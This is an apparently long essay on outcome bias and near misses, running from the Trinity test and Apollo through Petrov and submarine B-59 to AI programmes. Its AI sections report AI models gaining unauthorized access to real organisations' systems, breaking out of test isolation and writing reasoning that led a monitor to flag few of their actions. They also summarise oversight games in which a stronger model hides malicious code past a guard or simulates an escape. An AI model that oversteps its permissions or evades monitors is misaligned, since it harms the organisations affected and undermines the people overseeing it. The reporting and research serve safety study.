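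Castle Bravo is a weaker precedent for an error at Trinity than it first appears. People remember it because the calculation failed, so it is poor evidence of how often such calculations fail. The Trinity calculation also had more room for error. Predicting a yield means getting an amount right, and leaving out one reaction can make the prediction wrong, whereas the ignition argument required only that energy losses exceed gains. A threefold error could have reversed that conclusion at 100 billion degrees, but no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near that temperature. Castle Bravo does show that experts can leave out a reaction they think unimportant. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a similar risk, a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some way they had not considered.

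### One operation with two results

Someone who knows that Trinity ended safely may also rate the decision to test too highly. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias. In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. They rated decisions higher when the outcome was good, although the cases were otherwise alike and some said the outcome should not matter.

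Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of these cases with 692 people online. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from the operation itself. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and they rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct):

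| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |

The decision looks reasonable on the numbers given. If the 70 refers to people who survive the operation, the man can expect 10 more years without it and 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 with it, along with less pain. Everyone had to confirm they knew about the 8% before giving a rating, so they shouldn't have learned anything new about the risk from a failure. A participant might still have suspected that a physician whose patient did badly had missed some warning sign, which could explain part of the larger gap in the second row.

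The effect also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should probably or definitely not count. They rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64), though with so few people the 95% interval for the effect is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so they were not violating their own standard when they let it affect their ratings.

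FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication of the 1988 study. The replication used one scenario, and no group rated the decision without knowing the result, so it can't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it. Still, the difference in ratings is large, and the scenario closely resembles a technological gamble in which somebody accepts a known risk for a larger expected benefit.

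### What one success can show

Most people in the experiment were partly right, because an outcome can be evidence about a decision when nobody knows exactly how risky the plan was. Suppose a plan was equally likely to be safe, with a 1% chance of failure, or dangerous, with a 50% chance. Somebody tries it once and it works. A safe plan succeeds 99% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time, so the probability that this plan was safe rises from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50), or 66%. That still leaves about one chance in three that it was dangerous, and anyone who tried it again would face a 17% risk of failure.

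A failure would have been much more informative, cutting the chance that the plan was safe to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or 2%. In this example, people are right to lower their opinion of a plan sharply after it fails, but wrong to raise it nearly as much after it works. With the bypass operation, the result should not have changed their opinion either way, because the risk was known to be 8%.

The world's survival of the Trinity test was almost worthless as evidence that the test was safe. Suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the test carried a 1% risk of ending the world or no risk at all. Seeing the world survive would have raised their probability of no risk from 50% to only 50.25%. The calculations and later measurements show that the test was safe.

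Even proof that a plan was safe would not show that the people who chose it had good reason to think so. Someone who crosses a frozen lake without checking the ice may happen to be walking on ice a metre thick. The choice should be judged by what the person knew at the time, which for Trinity requires looking at letters and calculations from before July 16.

### The odds for Apollo 11

The 1969 moon landing is another gamble that people now remember as sound. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, the NASA engineer Jones (2019) reports that Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins put their chances of survival at 50-50. Jones takes this figure from another source, and it may be a garbled version of a less alarming estimate. In an interview released in 2012, Armstrong recalled thinking they had a 90% chance of getting home and a 50-50 chance of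 landing on the first attempt.

One safe return can't show which of these numbers is right. If the crew's chance of survival was equally likely to have been 50% or 90%, the return of Apollo 11 raised the probability of the higher figure to 64%. Either way, the astronauts accepted a risk that almost nobody would accept in an ordinary job. They may have been right to accept it, given how much they valued the mission, but their decision would have been just as good or bad if they had died on the Moon.

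Apollo's success also affected how NASA thought about risk. Early in the programme, NASA planners calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon. The agency's administrator feared that publishing such numbers would do "irreparable harm", and the analysis was stopped. Jones argues that engineers took the successful landings as proof that the estimates had been far too gloomy. NASA then designed the space shuttle without a proper risk analysis or a crew escape system. One internal estimate put the chance of a booster failure like the one that destroyed Challenger at 1 in 100,000. Two crews died in the shuttle's 135 flights.

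Jones calls the abandonment of risk analysis the ultimate cause of both shuttle disasters. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since money and politics also shaped the design, and a good analysis might have been ignored. But he argues convincingly that the early estimate frightened people into reducing the risks, so it may have been about right for the programme as it stood when the planners made it. The landings don't show that the estimate was wrong, because they took place after those risks had been reduced.

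### A Compton constant for AI

Some people who argue about AI cite Trinity as evidence that responsible scientists check for catastrophe before they act. Others cite it as a warning about a few scientists who secretly risked everyone's lives and were lucky. The physicists did check, and their answer was right, so the second reading is wrong if it means that they had no idea whether everyone would die. But however good the physics was, it is fair to complain that they checked their own work and decided on everyone else's behalf.

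Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, prefers the first version. In May 2025 he said that companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should calculate the probability that they will lose control of it, which he calls the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. His own estimate was 90%. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, this would create the political will for global safety rules.

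In the paper he wrote with Engels and colleagues, they try out a method using games in which one AI model plays a guard and a stronger one tries to get past it, for example by hiding malicious code in a program. They then imagine a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, up to a model 400 points above the first guard on a general ability scale. (On this scale, borrowed from chess ratings, a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven.) They estimated the chance that every step would work at 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated escape. The debating figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who guessed would get half the debates right.

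Engels and colleagues say that their games are simplified and that better estimates would need more realistic tests. In the simulated escape, for instance, a third model decides whether the AI succeeded, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The results also depend on the 400-point gap, and nobody knows how large the gap between a real superintelligence and its overseers would be. The estimates are useful for comparing methods of oversight, but they don't show that the real risk is close to 90%.

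It is reasonable to ask AI developers to calculate the risk of losing control of their systems, but the Trinity calculation is a poor model. The physicists had well-tested laws governing how nuclei repel each other and how hot air loses energy, so they could assume the more dangerous case wherever they were unsure and still reach a reassuring answer. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a system will escape control, so two careful companies could easily produce very different estimates. Engels and colleagues note that experts' views already range from that of Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is negligible, to that of Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the default outcome.

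A company would also have to make the decision repeatedly. Engels and colleagues show how quickly a small risk adds up if each round of oversight carries the same chance of permanent failure. At 1% a round, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 69 rounds.

Ord, who wrote with AI partly in mind, suggests precautions that don't depend on finding the right number. The Manhattan Project could have asked one group to make the strongest case against the test, and another to work on the ignition problem independently, to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. AI companies could do both. Before releasing a system, they could also publish the risk they are willing to accept, which for the Trinity test has to be reconstructed from an interview given 14 years later.

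## Nuclear close calls and what survival proves

Before the Trinity test, physicists could calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable calculation for nuclear war, so people who argue about that risk rely on history. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but on several occasions one came close, or seems to have. As precedents for AI, optimists cite the 81 years in which people have managed a dangerous technology, and pessimists cite the occasions when they nearly failed.

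### Five missiles on a screen

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre near Moscow, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on the tops of clouds had triggered the warnings, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL. Petrov's superiors praised him but later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

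Physics Today lists Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. These are good reasons, but Petrov gave them in interviews years later, when he knew no missiles had been coming. He also spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut", and he told the BBC in 2013 he had never been completely sure.

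Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov did. In some he decides not to notify his superiors, while in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* he flags the incident as a false alarm. His job was to pass a judgement up a chain of command that ended with the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and he had no missiles to launch himself.

Nobody knows what Andropov would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, the Russian mission to the United Nations objected that no government would have launched on the evidence of a single system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the radars were a separate check and would have shown no missiles. However, they could detect missiles only late in their flight of about half an hour, so Soviet leaders would have had to wait some very frightening minutes for that check. Tension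 was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

### Submarine B-59

The other case comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, unaware of the torpedoes, tracked the submarines and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal them to surface. The United States had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the submarine commanders said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On October 27 the Americans forced one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface. The chase is well documented in the logs of the American destroyers.

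Most of the evidence for what happened on board comes from memory. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* (2002), the officer who led B-59's radio-intercept team describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C, men fainting one after another, and about four hours of explosions against the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. He ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting "We will die but we will sink them all". Then he consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

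*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. But in 2012 one of them, Ryurik Ketov, told an interviewer that Savitsky had given it, although in Ketov's version this happened after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) gives the details. American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

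Ketov had been on a different submarine, and Savitsky had died by the time the story came out. Arkhipov, the only surviving eyewitness to events on the tower, spoke about them in public just once, in 1997. In that talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he confirmed the accounts of the planes, the searchlights and the captain's shock. He said that a commander in that position could have dived instinctively, and nobody would then have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or past it. He did not mention any order to use the torpedo, or his own part in stopping one. He was there to give the official version and was angry that the press had obtained a different one.

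Savitsky probably said something alarming, since two more members of B-59's crew later supported the story. It is unclear when he said it, or whether anybody would have acted on it. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a vote, although in a popular version of the story three officers had to agree on the launch and Arkhipov alone voted no.

### What stopped each one

Some of the barriers in these two cases existed so that a mistake would not start a war. Others just happened to be there.

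| What may have prevented disaster | Design or chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ground radars could check the satellites (1983) | Design | Good, but leaders might not have waited for them |
| The duty officer doubted the computer (1983) | A human check was design; Petrov's being on duty was chance | Mostly Petrov's own account |
| Arming the torpedo required permission from headquarters (1962) | Design | Reported for another submarine, B-130 |
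| Arkhipov was on board (1962) | Chance | Good |
| Equipment blocked the stairway (1962) | Chance | Ketov's second-hand account |

The third row is the hardest to assess. Burr and Blanton write that Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer responsible for the weapon warned that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, because the blast would have destroyed their own submarine. But the National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a requirement for permission would have prevented a launch only if the crew still obeyed it.

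The practice charges, an American safeguard meant as a harmless way to communicate, added to the danger. Orlov compared them to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. An American captain who took part in the chase later accepted that they might have sounded very different from below.

### Safeguards or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of accidents in the American nuclear forces to compare two theories. According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if it has backups, good training and a habit of learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accidents theory, argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on each other. The absence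 of any accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the first theory, but Sagan found so many near misses in the archives that he sided with the second.

One of his examples shows how a safeguard can cause trouble. During the missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at Volk Field in Wisconsin, so it sounded the order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

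Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear weapons, argued in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and historians overestimate how well people can control nuclear crises and tend to credit each good ending to good management. George Butler, who took command of America's nuclear bombers and missiles in 1991, attributed the avoidance of nuclear war to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention played the largest part (reprinted by Russia Matters). By contrast, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in *On the Brink, Really?* (2017) that most of the known incidents were much further from nuclear use than people say, and that caution and working safeguards explain the record better than luck does.

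We can compare these readings by asking what other people would have done in the same posts. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He thought they would have reported an attack, but this is only a guess. The submarines provide something closer to a test, because the Americans forced three of them to the surface and only B-59 carried Arkhipov. The captains of the other two did not fire either. The sample is tiny, but it is some evidence that training and self-preservation would have restrained Savitsky without Arkhipov's help. Burr and Blanton also partly credit luck, and think an accident on a boat with an exhausted crew was more likely than a deliberate launch.

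A dramatic close call also doesn't show that the ordinary safeguards were useless. Suppose an error has to get past three barriers to cause a war, and each barrier stops nine errors in ten. Of 1,000 errors, the first barrier stops 900, the second 90 and the third 9, and one causes a war. Historians will write more about the nine stopped at the last barrier, which may well be an officer's hunch, than about the 990 stopped by the first two.

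Counting how far each error got is therefore more informative than asking whether war broke out. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported such a count in 1980. Over 18 months, the American warning system had produced 151 false alarms, four of which led to orders raising the alert level of bombers and missiles. The early stages let through about 2.6% of false alarms, and that estimate is fairly solid. None of the four serious alarms went further, but even if each had had a 50% chance of doing so, all four would still have stopped one time in 16. The count is therefore almost worthless for estimating the reliability of the later stages, which matter most.

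### What 81 clean years support

People who say that deterrence works usually point to the period since 1945. If the chance of nuclear use in war is p each year, the chance of getting through 81 years without it is (1 − p)^81. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%. Any lower constant risk would give more than a 5% chance of 81 years without nuclear use, so we can't use the record to rule it out by the usual 95% standard.

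| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |

The bottom two rows imply very different futures, but the record is only weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely would, after 81 clean years, give the lower one a probability of only 68%. The calculation also doesn't mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of being under 3.6%, because that would require an assumption about how likely each level of risk was to begin with.

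The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year and that one year's outcome didn't affect the next. It also counts the years from just after the bombing of Nagasaki. Only one country had the bomb until the first Soviet test in 1949, so it might be fairer to count from then. That leaves 77 years and raises the limit slightly, to 3.8%.

The assumption of constant risk is much less plausible, since 1962 was clearly more dangerous than 1995. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, listed 13 cases of near nuclear use since 1962. If all the danger lay in those episodes and each was equally dangerous, the same method allows a risk of up to 21% per episode. That figure is unreliable too, because the cases were chosen for looking close and some governments have released far more of their records than others. The absence of nuclear use since 1962 is therefore compatible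 with a small, steady risk, but also with a few occasions that each carried roughly a one-in-five chance of nuclear use.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some people think even this reads too much into survival, because nobody could have observed anything else. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, makes this argument, mainly about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. People can find traces of a catastrophe only if it left somebody to look for them, so the worst kinds will be missing from the record.

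If 1,000 planets with life each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and only one stricken planet in ten had observers afterwards, about 500 planets would escape and about 50 of the stricken ones would have observers. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, would then have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts this reasoning and concludes that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that fairly small human actions could set it off.

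In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the comparison with survivorship bias. Thomas argues, in essence, that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and that this evidence offsets the missing histories. To see how, we can add to the earlier planets 1,000 safer ones, where the chance of the catastrophe is only 10%. About 900 of these escape and 10 of the rest recover, so about 910 have observers.

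If an observer finds no catastrophe in the planet's past, the chance that the planet belongs to the dangerous group falls from 50% to 36%, because 500 dangerous planets and 900 safer ones have clean histories. An outsider who could see all 2,000 planets and picked a clean one at random would get the same answer, so the observer has no bias to correct. A clean history would seem to be hardly any evidence if we compared only the rates among planets with observers, which are 91% in the dangerous group (500 of 550) and 99% in the safer group (900 of 910). That comparison leaves out the fact that the safer group has many more planets with observers.

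The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. In a common illustration, a prisoner survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. This example seems to favour Thomas, although some theories of how to reason about one's own existence give a different answer.

For nuclear weapons, it matters little who is right. One torpedo fired at an American destroyer would have left billions of people to record it, and even a full-scale war in 1983 would probably have left some. The limit of 3.6% covers any use in war, and very few such uses would have removed the people doing the calculation.

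### How near misses change what people do

A clean record also affects how people behave, whatever it proves. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space industry contractors read about Chris, the manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, Chris skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. The rest read that the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost.

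Readers rated Chris much better after the lucky escape than after the loss, and about as well as after the trouble-free mission. Outcome bias explains part of this. But unlike readers of the trouble-free version, readers of the lucky version had learned that the flaw was real, and they did not rate Chris lower for it.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a severe dust storm, with a 40% chance that its wheels would fail. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on. They had already been told the risk, so the earlier storms gave them no reason to revise it. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss makes the same probability feel less dangerous. This is close to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

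Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed in 2012 that whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. Their participants made decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after a near miss that came across as a disaster that did not happen. If it came across as a disaster that almost happened, this effect disappeared or people took more precautions instead. The pattern held for people with and without real experience of the hazard.

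These were hypothetical choices with little at stake, but there is similar evidence from airlines. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the carriers became safer after accidents and after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

Describing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened is sometimes misleading. People can say this of a storm that turns away 300 kilometres from the coast or one that turns away at the beach, but the description fits only the second. The phrase "81 years without nuclear war" is reassuring and "the man who saved the world" is alarming, but neither includes an estimate of the risk.

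### AI models in real systems

In 2026 AI developers began to report near misses of their own, none of which caused catastrophic harm. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In a separate British government test, with internet access deliberately switched on, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An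 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment in September. It now thought the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. It also cautioned against exaggerating the incidents, because each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and none of the models tried to hide what it had done.

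Unlike the nuclear record, the September assessment has a denominator. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the search was automated, and automated tools can be misled. In the worst incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

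The other is the ability to rerun an incident. One model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, which looks like a safeguard working. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it kept attacking most of the time, so its stopping may have been "a lucky outcome". Pelopidas and Tertrais can only argue about whether a different officer would have behaved like Petrov. Researchers can estimate by experiment how often an AI model would act the same way again, though a rerun is a simulation and the model may detect that.

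Several barriers failed or were absent. The isolation from the internet failed, the models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, as is normal in such tests, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has since built monitors that reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, which is encouraging but expected, since the incidents prompted the monitors. In a simulated version of one task, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model in the worst incident.

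The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

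If they are right, nobody designed the most important barrier in 2026, and developers are working to remove it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

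Constant risk is therefore a much worse assumption for AI than for nuclear weapons, where it is already doubtful. Suppose that each new generation of models has one incident of this kind, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 for the first incident and doubles with each one after it. The first five incidents would all pass without catastrophe about 97% of the time. The eighth would carry a risk of about 13%.

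## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for AI programmes

The atomic bomb is used as a warning in arguments about AI risk, but the programme that built it is also a popular model for developing AI. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, instead describes the mission as inspired by the Apollo programme. Energy secretary Chris Wright mentioned both programmes, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

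### The first year of the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs the mission and wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It is building a platform to give researchers government datasets, supercomputers and AI agents that can test hypotheses. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. As McKenzie points out, the order didn't commit any money.

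The Department of Energy has funded the Genesis Mission in stages. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for projects, largely at its own laboratories, according to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. It then invited applications and received more than 5,000 proposals, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July 2026 it selected 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Twelve larger awards worth $159 million followed in October, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*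 (2026).

By late November, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission and companies had promised $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion comes from the existing budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall. Darío Gil, the mission's director, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million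 for work related to the mission. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

It is too early to say whether science has become more productive, and it isn't obvious how to tell. In October 2026 the Department of Energy launched a programme of metascience, the study of how science works, to support the doubling goal (*The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026).

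In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project its top recommendation. According to MeriTalk, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that in practice this would mean contracts with AI companies, and he also mentioned Apollo.

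### What the two programmes cost

The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, compared the two programmes with federal energy research in 2009, when people were calling for a Manhattan Project for energy. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, with costs in 2008 dollars:

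| Programme | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The 0.4% figure has become a standard measure of national effort. Epoch AI, a research institute, used it to estimate how much computing power a national AI project could buy. This is a reasonable use of an unusual case, because it relies only on the United States having once been willing to spend that much. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate today's equivalent at $100 billion a year, but they treat 0.4% as the usual annual level when it was the peak.

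The Genesis Mission is far smaller than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. If agencies and companies spent their whole $7.5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.025% of a $30 trillion economy, a sixteenth of the peak share for either project.

The research service also identified three things that the bomb and the Moon landing had in common. Both were responses to a threat from a foreign enemy. Both had one clear goal, so everybody would know when it had been reached. In both cases the government was the customer. Energy research, by contrast, was supposed to make energy clean, cheap and secure at the same time, and it could succeed only if private buyers wanted the results.

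Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on industrial plants, though people who call for a new one usually seem to have the scientists in mind. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that made the plutonium and enriched uranium accounted for about 80% of the cost, and the laboratory at Los Alamos for only 4%. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what it was for. The 297 Genesis projects are nearly all research, so they correspond to the 4% spent on Los Alamos.

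Wellerstein's larger complaint is about the project's secrecy. Congress couldn't examine the budget, and only a handful of people discussed how to use the weapon. American voters didn't know about the project, but Soviet spies still got into it. He finds that calls for "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and became common after it, for causes including cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. He thinks only a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb would justify another Manhattan Project.

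### Six programmes that fell short

Both models are famous because they worked. Governments have started many other ambitious technical programmes, and these six did worse:

| Programme | Aim | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium research, 1939–45 | A reactor and possibly a bomb | About 8 million Reichsmarks (roughly $2 million) | No bomb and no working reactor |
| American nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946–61 | A bomber that could stay in the air for days | About $1 billion | Reactors ran jet engines on the ground, but no aircraft flew on nuclear power |
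| American energy research, 1975–80 | Clean, affordable and secure energy | $40 billion in 2008 dollars | Some useful advances, but continued dependence on imported oil |
| US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980–86 | Fuel from coal and shale equal to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 | About $20 billion available at first, most of it never spent | A few plants, with output far below the target |
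| Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–92 | Computers that could reason and understand ordinary language | More than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Prototypes that had little commercial use |
| Human Brain Project, European Union, 2013–23 | A computer simulation of the whole human brain | About €600 million | No such simulation, but brain atlases and shared research tools |

These six programmes were chosen because they are well-known disappointments, just as Apollo was chosen because it is a well-known success. The table leaves out middling programmes that nobody writes about and good ones that never became famous for their success. Two successes and six failures therefore don't mean that a quarter of such programmes succeed. The table can only show whether the traits people admire in Apollo also appear in failures.

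The German programme may not belong in this group. Wellerstein describes it as exploratory, because Germany never committed the people or money needed to produce a bomb. The Americans spent about a thousand times as much. Germany spent so little partly because its army doubted that a bomb would be ready in time, so the difference in spending doesn't by itself show that money decided the outcome.

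The nuclear aircraft is a much better comparison. In 1948 an expert panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that nuclear flight was feasible and would take about 15 years and more than $1 billion. The government spent about that much over about that long. The engineers' basic problem was that shielding heavy enough to protect the crew made it hard for the aircraft to take off. On March 28, 1961 President Kennedy cancelled the programme, telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote". On May 25 he asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. Nobody could have known that spring which programme would later look foolish, although Kennedy's advisers had reasons to prefer the Moon.

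### Failures that may have been good bets

Several of the disappointments look better on a closer reading. *Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?* (2001), the National Research Council's review of federal energy research, found that about $7 billion spent on energy efficiency had produced benefits of around $30 billion. Most of the benefit came from a few inexpensive projects on refrigerators, lighting and window glass. Those successes aren't very memorable, and nobody proposes them as models for AI programmes.

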